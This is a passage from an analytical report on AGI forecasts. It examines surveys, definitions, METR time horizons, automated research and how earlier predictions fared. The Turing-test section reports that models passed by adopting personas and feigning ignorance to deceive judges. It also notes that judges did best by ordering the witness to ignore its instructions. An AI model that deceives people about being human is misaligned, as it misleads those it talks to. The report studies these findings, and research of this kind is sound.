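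| Share covered in 20 years | Constant speed | Speed doubles every 20 years | Speed doubles every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 | 68 | 39 |
| 10% | 180 | 49 | 30 |

If the speed of progress doubles every twenty years, a field makes about 1.4 times as much progress in the second decade as in the first. A specialist going by memory could easily miss a difference of that size. A specialist could therefore honestly answer "5%, with no noticeable acceleration" whether the field has 380 years to go or 68.

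The later answers Hanson received suggest that progress did speed up. Unlike the respondents who told him in 2012 that they had noticed no acceleration, four who answered between 2014 and 2016 had noticed some. Three of them placed it in the previous two to five years, when deep learning took over much of the field.

A larger survey gave much earlier dates. AI Impacts asked similar questions in its 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, and its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies Hanson's arithmetic to 107 of the answers. Their median implies human-level ability in 2056, 36 years after 2020. Hanson's own answers, treated the same way, imply 372 years. The 2016 survey also asked directly how long it would be until a 50% chance of HLMI, and the median answer again pointed to 2056, so asking about past progress doesn't automatically produce late dates.

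Experience explains at least part of the difference:

| Time in the subfield | Respondents | Median years left, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years (also in the row above) | 8 | 142 |

Hanson asked only veterans. Newcomers may exaggerate the progress they have seen, or veterans may be averaging a recent fast period with a long slow one. If the fast period continues, the newcomers' estimates are the better guide. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought progress in their subfield had been speeding up, which favours the second explanation, although eight veterans are too few to show much.

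Treating subfields separately is also a problem. AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If AGI needs every subfield, it will arrive only when the slowest one gets there, and robotic grasping alone would take thousands of years at the rate Dollar described. But language models improved translation, summarising and question answering together, with one method. Hanson's survey could not have captured the effect of such a method before it existed.

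### The survey of AI's scientific society

Sceptics most often cite a survey in a March 2025 report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Brooks was one of the report's 24 authors. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents from the wider AI community, of whom 67% were mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

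The 76% figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and just over 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose embodied AI (systems with bodies). If the share who chose AGI was in the same range, about 150 to 260 people answered the AGI questions, and they were probably those most interested in the subject.

Their scepticism fits with other answers. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, a view close to Marcus's. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists long-term planning, continual learning and memory of past events among the abilities the report found missing. Yet the report's chapter on embodied AI states that there are "no intrinsic obstacles" to building agents that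 match or exceed people.

Press coverage overstated what the 76% showed. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* goes too far, because someone can think that scaling is necessary and still doubt that it is enough. Fortune (2025) set the figure beside Sam Altman's and Dario Amodei's predictions as evidence that academics disagreed with them. The figure does support LeCun, whom the article quotes as saying that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". But the survey question didn't mention a date, so a researcher who ticked "very unlikely" could expect the missing idea next year or in 2150.

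It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), a catalogue of arguments like these, limits the phrase to known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas". People can disagree about whether training a language model to reason for an hour was a new idea or an extension of an old one. A respondent who in March 2025 took the phrase to mean only bigger models trained on more text could have answered "very unlikely" and not been surprised by anything that has happened since.

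### From a missing idea to a date

Suppose someone largely agrees with the 76% and gives scaling alone a 15% chance of producing AGI by 2035. If scaling fails, this person sees a 40% chance that researchers find what is missing and build it by then:

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.49

This forecaster sees an even chance of AGI within about nine years, despite thinking that current methods probably won't suffice. Hassabis has similarly named long-term memory and hierarchical planning (breaking a goal into smaller goals) among the things models lacked, but still expects AGI within three years.

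The date of AGI therefore depends on how long the missing ideas will take to find, which critics of language models have written much less about. Past advances allow a crude estimate. Deep learning had its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, the transformer design behind today's language models appeared in 2017, and the first widely used reasoning models came out in 2024. The average gap between these steps is six years, so if AGI needs two more of the same size, it would arrive around 2036. Counting different steps could change the estimate, and AI that speeds up research would shorten the gaps. But a sceptic who thinks AGI is decades away because something is missing has to argue either that many ideas are missing or that they are unusually hard to find.

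LeCun and Chollet no longer argue that AGI is further off than its builders say. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. By October his estimate was several years, if not a decade. He said this was no different from Altman's "several thousand days", but added that it could take much longer. Chollet cut his estimate from about ten years to about five in 2025, after reasoning models began to solve puzzles unlike those in their training. Both still thought that scaling up language models would not be enough, but Chollet thought the laboratories had started to do something else.

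Marcus cites Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, as another expert who doubts the builders. In October 2025 Karpathy said AGI was a decade away, or 2035. LeCun's forecast is about 2034 or later, and Chollet's is about 2030. These critics expect AGI sooner than the researchers surveyed in 2023, who gave 2047, and the LEAP experts, whose answers imply about 2057.

The most distant dates come from Hanson, who estimated a century or more, and Brooks, who guessed 2200 in 2018 for a book of interviews by the writer Martin Ford. Hanson extrapolated from decades of slow progress, and Brooks from decades of watching robots fall short of expectations. Neither case depends on a particular flaw in language models, so a new architecture alone would not give either man a reason to move his date. Hanson would have a reason if progress sped up across many fields at once, because his calculation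 assumes a constant pace.

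## The questions on which the positions part

Forecasters looking at the same models can predict that AGI will arrive in 2028, 2057 or 2200. They disagree mostly about whether AGI is defined by cognitive ability or by replacing workers affordably, whether current methods can produce it, whether success on well-defined tasks carries over to ordinary work, and how much AI can speed up its own development.

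### Ability or affordable replacement

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis define AGI by what a system can do. The LEAP panel's definition also requires that someone sells the system at an acceptable price, and the large surveys of machine-learning researchers also compare the cost of machines and workers. Legg gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028, while LEAP's headline year is 2050. We can start from Legg's milestone and add LEAP's requirements to see how much of that 22-year gap the definitions could explain.

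Legg expects three to six years between minimal AGI and full AGI. That gap is a reasonable proxy for the time between AI matching a typical person and AI matching a professional in the top tenth.

The price limit adds more. Suppose the first system that can do all this work costs 100 times as much as the people it would replace. LEAP allows five times, so the price must fall by a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If the price fell at that rate:

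log(20) ÷ log(6) ≈ 1.7 years

The cost of running a system may well fall more slowly than the cost of training one. If it fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, the combined rate for hardware and algorithms under Ajeya Cotra's 2020 assumptions, the necessary drop would take 5.6 years. Finally, a company has to release the system and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies, which might take one to three years, though that is a guess.

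| What LEAP requires beyond minimal AGI | Years it might add |
|---|---|
| The ability of top professionals | 3–6 |
| A price of at most five times the human cost | 2–6 |
| Public release and the panel's agreement | 1–3 |
| Total | 6–15 |

This moves the 2028 date to between 2034 and 2043. The upper end is probably too late, because prices can fall while abilities are still improving, but even that leaves at least seven of the 22 years of disagreement. The true gap is about 29 years, because the panel's unconditional 50% date is about 2057, and definitions explain between a fifth and a half of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly concludes that people who share a definition, work at the same organisation and look at the same data often still disagree widely.

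Price already matters in practice. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, about four times the figure for mid-August. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reach $23,000. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, so the AI help OpenAI gives a typical researcher has the list price of a second, very well-paid researcher, and OpenAI still needs the first researcher. The sums are much less favourable for a bookkeeper who costs $300 a day, because LEAP's limit would allow only $1,500 a day for a complete replacement.

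Before AGI arrives, LEAP could test how much of the disagreement is about definitions by asking its members to forecast when Legg's minimal AGI will arrive, as well as its own milestone. If the median expert answered 2032, the panel would mostly be disagreeing with Legg about prices and professions, while an answer of 2050 would mean that they disagree about the technology.

### Whether current methods are enough

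Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Ben Goertzel think language models need a substantial addition to reach artificial general intelligence. Forecasts based on computing power mostly assume that more chips and better algorithms will be enough. The two views are closer than they look, because "better algorithms" can include much of what the critics say is missing.

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have contributed more to AI progress in recent years than bigger training runs. His company, Anthropic, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, whereas outsiders had typically guessed higher.

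Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so a model trained with 10²⁶ used about 320 times as much computation. If algorithms improved sixfold every year for six years, they contributed a factor of 6⁶ ≈ 47,000. At the threefold annual rate in John Crox's analysis of Cotra's model, the factor is 3⁶ = 729. By this rough comparison, the gain from better algorithms was between about 2 and 150 times the gain from extra computation.

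Some measures of progress may leave something out. Kaplan discusses "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. That loss has fallen over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it does not reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Much of the recent improvement in programming and mathematics comes from that stage.

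LeCun was right that bigger models alone would not have produced the progress so far. But the companies he criticises made the other improvements, and one of those improvements, training models to reason at length, undermined his argument that errors must accumulate. It is still unclear whether the same kind of work will close the remaining gaps.

Unfamiliar problems look like less of an obstacle than they did in 2024. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, but only when the software kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Most of its failures without that help must therefore have come from losing track of what it had worked out rather than from an inability to work out new rules. This is evidence against the view that language models can only recombine familiar material, at least for puzzles with clear goals.

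AI models still perform very unevenly. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that match experts on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. This unevenness matters most for definitions of AGI that require every human ability. A system that scores 99 on nine abilities and 20 on the tenth averages 91, but the 20 disqualifies it under the DeepMind Institute's definition.

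There is less evidence on continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. Keeping notes between requests helps, as the puzzles show, but doesn't change the model. An employee learns which customers exaggerate and which parts of the code nobody should touch, often without being able to write it down. METR's tests deliberately exclude this kind of learning. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people METR times with new hires or freelance contractors, who don't know the project. A model can match them and still be far behind someone who has worked on the project for a year.

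Robots are further behind, but only some definitions of AGI require them. Rodney Brooks thinks no humanoid robot in use is anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. Even if the figure were 1%, reaching 100% would take log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings. Robots would match a person's productivity in mid-2033 if theirs doubled every year, or in early 2040 if it doubled every two years. Nobody has established either rate. A slow rate would delay full automation of labour (FAOL) and strict HLMI, but not minimal AGI.

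A direct test of continual learning would be to give a model and a group of new employees the same job for six months, without retraining the model. If the model improved as much as the people did, using only its notes, the critics would lose their best remaining argument. If successive models all started brilliantly but never got beyond the level of a new hire, the critics would have a strong case that current methods lack something. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a current method, or the losing side could claim that a successful model used its own approach.

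### From tidy tasks to ordinary work

METR's chart of time horizons has become the main evidence that AI will soon handle long projects. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling it the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Critics of the chart think it measures the wrong sort of work.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the average time of those who succeed. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon describes how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent takes. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

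In March 2025 the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. A simple rule fits both figures:

odds of success = 50% horizon ÷ task length

For a 15-minute task, the odds are 60 ÷ 15, or 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance. The rule is approximate because METR fits a separate curve for each model.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's results from November. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, a working month of 167 hours is not far off:

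log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings

2.6 × 3.6 ≈ 9.5 months, or about September 2027

The growth rate of METR's time horizon seems fairly solid. The horizon rose from one hour to 27 hours in the 20 months since March 2025, which is about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, although METR changed its tasks in between. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

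The horizons themselves are much less certain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that 31 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 set would take a person at least eight hours, but that METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) notes that when Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later, its horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. That is only 1.2 doublings, so it would move the date of a month-long horizon by about four months.

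Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take thirty. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Models could therefore move quickly from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, which accounts for some of the fast growth before 2025 but not the growth since then, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

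A month-long horizon would still fall well short of AGI. The rule above gives these chances of success:

| Task length for a skilled person | With a 27-hour horizon | With a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 96% | 99% |
| One day (8 hours) | 77% | 95% |
| One week (40 hours) | 40% | 81% |
| One month (167 hours) | 14% | 50% |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 1% | 8% |

An employee who failed at half of their month-long projects and a fifth of their week-long ones would soon lose the job. Retrying helps less than one might expect, because a model can fail the same task every time. On tasks of around two hours, which was roughly its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

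The table also covers only software and closely related work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a model had a 167-hour horizon in programming but a horizon 1,000 times shorter in some other desk job, it would complete ten-minute tasks in that job only half the time. At 3.6 months per doubling, that job would lag programming by three years, or by at least six if progress there were half as fast.

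The positions also differ on how much the tidiness of the tasks matters. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and until recently software could score nearly all of them. Most jobs involve other people, vague aims and results that someone has to judge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* detects faster progress on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so companies can easily train on them.

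Some of METR's new tests depend on judgment. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at tasks that require judgment too. A year ago, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

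OpenAI's records show how agents do on work that researchers actually need. In October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Taking 2.8 hours as the middle of that range, the rule turns these into horizons:

March: (0.23 ÷ 0.77) × 2.8 ≈ 0.8 hours

October: (0.46 ÷ 0.54) × 2.8 ≈ 2.4 hours

The horizon for real research work is about a tenth of the longest that METR measures, but it nearly tripled in seven months, doubling about every 4.6 months. If it keeps growing at that rate from 2.4 hours, it will reach 167 hours, or a month of work, in early 2029. On this evidence, the untidiness of real work delays a month-long horizon by about a year and a half, which can't explain forecasts of AGI in the 2050s.

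Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the same data far more pessimistically. He uses 80% horizons, and his figures imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and 9 for Google's. He compares these with 26.7 hours, which he extrapolates from other benchmarks, and concludes that the charts overstate real ability more than a hundredfold. But METR's own 27 hours is a 50% horizon, and by the rule the matching 80% horizon is about seven hours. That reduces the gap with OpenAI's tasks to a factor of about 34. Naam gets 33 when he compares the same models on both sides.

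Some of the remaining gap may come from tasks that no agent could have completed, perhaps because the request was unclear or a file was missing. Suppose 15% of OpenAI's tasks are like this. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which requires odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. An agent that succeeds on 46% of all tasks succeeds on 54% of the possible ones, and its horizon on those is 3.3 hours. Dividing by 16 gives about 12 minutes, the figure Naam's comparison implies. The 15% is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that a modest share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon.

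It wouldn't explain his other finding, that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. People may have been giving the agents harder work as they improved. That may also be the right way to use them, in which case a company's success rate will never look impressive. To test whether harder work explains the slow growth, researchers could have each new model attempt the same set of finished projects from real companies, including their old emails and half-written documents. The people who needed the original work would judge the results without knowing who had produced them. If horizons on these projects doubled every four or five months through 2027, the objection that benchmarks are too tidy would be very weak.

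### What automated researchers can speed up

The earliest dates depend on automated research greatly speeding up progress. Most of the surveyed researchers doubted that it would, partly because they thought cheap computation had mattered more than researchers' effort.

OpenAI's agents are much better at some parts of research than others. They succeed at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write the code that serves models to users. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a human to intervene at least once, and that very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. By mid-August, the agents were nevertheless doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday.

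If AI instantly did 46% of a researcher's work, the other 54% would take as long as before, so the researcher would be 1 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 1.9 times as fast. Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, according to Cotra. The two companies may differ, but the figures also measure different things. The 46% applies only to tasks of one length that people chose to hand over, and agents also do a lot of extra work that nobody would have had time for. Some of that extra work must be worth much less than what the researchers do themselves, so 12 times the output need not mean 12 times the progress.

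Computation can limit the pace of research however fast the researchers become. If testing an idea takes 20 hours of programming and then 100 hours on the company's chips, AI that cuts the programming to one hour reduces the total from 120 hours to 101, a saving of only about 16%. The researcher could use the spare time to prepare other tests, but would need available chips to run them.

How much this matters depends on how easily labour can make up for a shortage of chips. The square-root formula behind Cotra's estimates assumes that it can do so quite well. A more pessimistic assumption is that half the time behind each discovery goes on people's work and half on waiting for experiments, and that extra labour shortens only the first half. With the same number of chips:

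| Research labour | Pace of discovery, square-root formula | Pace of discovery, half the time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times as much | 10 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled is hard to reconcile with the last column. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires a two- to threefold increase in the pace of discovery, and no value in the last column exceeds 2. So if METR's central estimate is right and AI labour is the cause, waiting for experiments limits progress less than the pessimistic assumption implies. The low end of METR's uncertainty interval, about 1.3, would fit either column.

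*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. The unredacted case for acceleration rests largely on an internal index of capabilities. Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could show a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is much clearer when the company's unreleased models are included.

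Events at OpenAI in August give some evidence that chips are scarce. Security restrictions cut the computation going to certain experiments with its Astra models by 59% in a week. Researchers almost immediately used the freed chips for other experiments, which made up about 85% of the drop. They evidently had more worthwhile experiments than they had chips to run. Kaplan also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithms have driven most of the recent gains, but researchers need computation to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

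Better research judgment could get around the shortage. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, choosing experiments well enough to raise that to one in five would double the pace of discovery with the same number of chips. But the evidence for AI's abilities is weakest on judgment. People still set the research priorities at OpenAI, and METR's staff did not find the evaluations that models designed useful. An AI with excellent research judgment would do much more to make the early dates plausible than one that wrote code ten times faster than current models.

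A company could test this by giving two groups of teams the same number of chips, letting only one group use the newest models, and comparing the improvements each group finds over several months. Without such a test, outsiders need regular figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing power. Outsiders could use both figures to see whether progress keeps accelerating as AI takes over more of the work. If AI's share of research rose steeply through 2027 while progress stayed at about twice its old pace, chips would probably be the limit, and any forecast that depends on runaway acceleration would have to shift years later.

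## Predictions compared with what happened

It is too early to check most forecasts of AGI, but the same people have made hundreds of narrower predictions, many of which can now be checked. Most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do by 2026, above all in mathematics. The best-known overestimates were mostly about how soon AI would change jobs and daily life.

A dated claim is correct if the event, as the claim worded it, had happened by the stated date. The error in a median date is the number of years between that date and the event. A probability gets the squared-error score described earlier, where lower is better and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

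Forecasts with distant dates are harder to judge, because the only errors visible in 2026 are cases where AI arrived early. If a panel gives a milestone a median date of 2050 and AI reaches it in 2026, the panel was 24 years out, but if AI won't reach it until 2075, nobody can see that error before 2050. If well-calibrated forecasters had given each of 100 unrelated milestones a 10% chance of happening by 2026, about ten would have happened by now, and a list of only those ten would make the forecasts look far too late. Predictions that can be checked on a fixed date are fairer evidence, because they can be wrong in either direction.

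### The four milestones of 2009

The participants at AGI-09 forecast four milestones, and AI has reached at least one of them.

| Milestone | Median date | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade schoolwork | 2030 | Language models could do it by 2023 | Met about 7 years early |
| Turing test | 2040 | Models passed at 5 minutes, then at 15 | Short version met about 15 years early, one-hour version open |
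| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | AI solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 | Met about 19 years early if mathematics counts |
| Superhuman intelligence | 2040s or earlier | Not yet | Open |

The schoolwork prediction is the clearest case. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 92% of a standard set of grade-school word problems, and it also passed exams meant for much older students. One participant was also right to warn that a program might pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grade child, since GPT-4 learned nothing from one day to the next unless OpenAI retrained it.

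*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the three-party form of the test that Alan Turing proposed. Judges exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then picked the one who seemed human. They picked GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games, compared with the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart.

That result depended on instructing the model to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the journal version of the study, Jones and Bergen (2026) report that GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games when told simply to convince the judge that it was human. Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56% with the persona and 38% without it. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, so the judges were not just guessing.

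The organisers of the 2009 survey had been thinking of an hour's conversation. The journal version goes some way towards this with a 15-minute test, in which GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Because GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4.5, the best way to see the effect of the extra time is to look at Llama's games against judges recruited from the same paid website. Its share of wins fell from 65% at five minutes to 56% at fifteen. With about 150 games at each length, that drop could easily be chance. If it is real, and each tripling of the time costs the model another nine points, then for an hour-long test:

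65 − 9 × log₃(60 ÷ 5) ≈ 45%

This would be close to a pass for a model released in 2024. Jones and Bergen list tests of an hour or more, expert judges and payment for right answers as future work. It is therefore still unsettled whether a model can pass the version the 2009 organisers had in mind, but a pass will probably come soon.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects instead that many of these studies use a version of the test too short and simple to reveal much about human-like thinking, and that a perfect imitation should never win more than half the time. On this view, a 73% win rate is a kind of failure, because the judges noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so one person would often beat another in the same test.

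The judges' behaviour is a better reason not to read too much into the result. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed something bizarre or ordered the witness to ignore its instructions. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human, so a machine has to feign ignorance to pass, as one participant in 2009 predicted. When the preprint came out in March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, so AI passed the short test well before it could do most of what a person can.

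### Does a proof count as Nobel-quality science?

The strongest evidence for the Nobel milestone is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

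A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in the library, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

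Alpöge did a good deal of the work. In his own account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Among other contributions, Claude specified how long a certain chain of constructions should be, a choice that Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

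Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta Magazine*'s observation that the Riemann proof took months of expert guidance, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October needed only one prompt each. The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem, like the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI's model had solved in September.

If mathematics counts, AI reached the 2009 survey's Nobel milestone in 2026. Mathematics has no Nobel prize, but the survey used the phrase to describe a level of quality, and few results in any field would meet it more easily than these mathematical ones. If only physics, chemistry or medicine count, it is reasonable to call the milestone open. Scientists in those fields have to decide which experiments are worth doing, and no program can check that decision line by line, as it can a proof. Half of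 the 2024 chemistry prize was for AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but that doesn't settle the matter because the prize went to people for building the program.

A Nobel prize also usually rewards a discovery that the scientist can explain. Alpöge released no version of these proofs for people to read, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but will need years to understand why.

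The 2009 participants did better than the size of these errors suggests. All three milestones came early, but spreading the median forecasts evenly between their 10% and 50% years gives each about a one in five chance of arriving by the time it did: 22% for the schoolwork milestone by 2023, 20% for the Turing test by 2025 and 20% for Nobel-quality science by 2026. The three early arrivals were also not independent, since large language models have been roughly the general breakthrough that some participants seem to have imagined.

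The participants also assumed that funding would stay at its 2009 level, and most thought that even $100 billion a year would make little difference to their predicted dates. AI companies now spend several times that. Money, and the computing power it buys, probably mattered more than the participants thought.

### Forecasts about mathematics

Later groups had far more information than the participants at AGI-09, but their forecasts about mathematics were less accurate. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a problem of Millennium Prize rank, a wait of thirty years, but it took 21 months.

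| Forecast | Made in | Date or chance given | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, Olympiad gold medal | 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 | 10 years |
| Specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 | 5 years |
| AI researchers, problem of Millennium Prize rank | December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 | 28 years |
| LEAP experts, AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem | 2025 | 10% by 2027 | September 2026 | Score of 0.81 |
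| Todd, similar question | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 | September 2026 | Score of 0.86 |
| Metaculus, proof of the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | About 2035 | November 2026 | 9 years |

Nearly all of these are distant dates that AI overtook, the kind of forecast that can only look too slow. The size of the surprise still tells us something. If a person has a median wait of thirty years and thinks the event equally likely in every remaining year, the chance they give to the first 21 months is:

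1 − 0.5^(1.75 ÷ 30) ≈ 4%

Even a good forecaster will see a few events happen earlier than predicted. But the Olympiad, Navier–Stokes and Riemann hypothesis results all came early, and that is hard to attribute entirely to luck, even though they depended on the same advances.

LEAP's experts gave the breakthrough a median chance of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. A quarter of them gave it at least an even chance by 2030. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted it publicly, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy", Todd reports.

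People who follow mathematics closely foresaw little of what happened, even a few months ahead. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on a question about prime numbers. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may well have been true, since the decisive advances began in October, according to Alpöge's timeline. The Metaculus forecast for the date of a proof was in the 2040s in July and 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that many users of such sites don't update old predictions, so forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than those dates. Claude did no better when a forecaster asked it for the chance of a proof within 40 days. It answered 0.05% and described anything above 0.5%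 as badly miscalibrated.

Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, gives two reasons for his own 7% forecast. He hadn't expected AI to master hard problems with known answers so quickly, and he had thought there might be a large gap between solving those and having new ideas. Many others shared his doubt about new ideas, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small.

Whether a forecast counts as correct sometimes depends on how the question is worded. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035 from only 17 forecasters, who gave roughly a one in four chance of it happening before 2030. The question requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so a correct AI proof can leave it unresolved for years during peer review.

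AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that collects predictions, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with a hit because Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. That grade is too generous. In an exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky had put the chance of a gold at 16% or more, and Christiano had put it at 8%. Those figures give Brier scores of 0.71 and 0.85, where lower is better. Yudkowsky was closer than Christiano, and both were closer than the superforecasters of 2022, who gave it about 2%, but none of them predicted that it would happen.

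Since the Riemann proof, some forecasters may have overcorrected. In a real-money market, the probability that someone will resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the new one is an overreaction.

### Forecasts that fell due

Short-range forecasts of test scores and revenue show the same tendency, but much more mildly.

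| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld score, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
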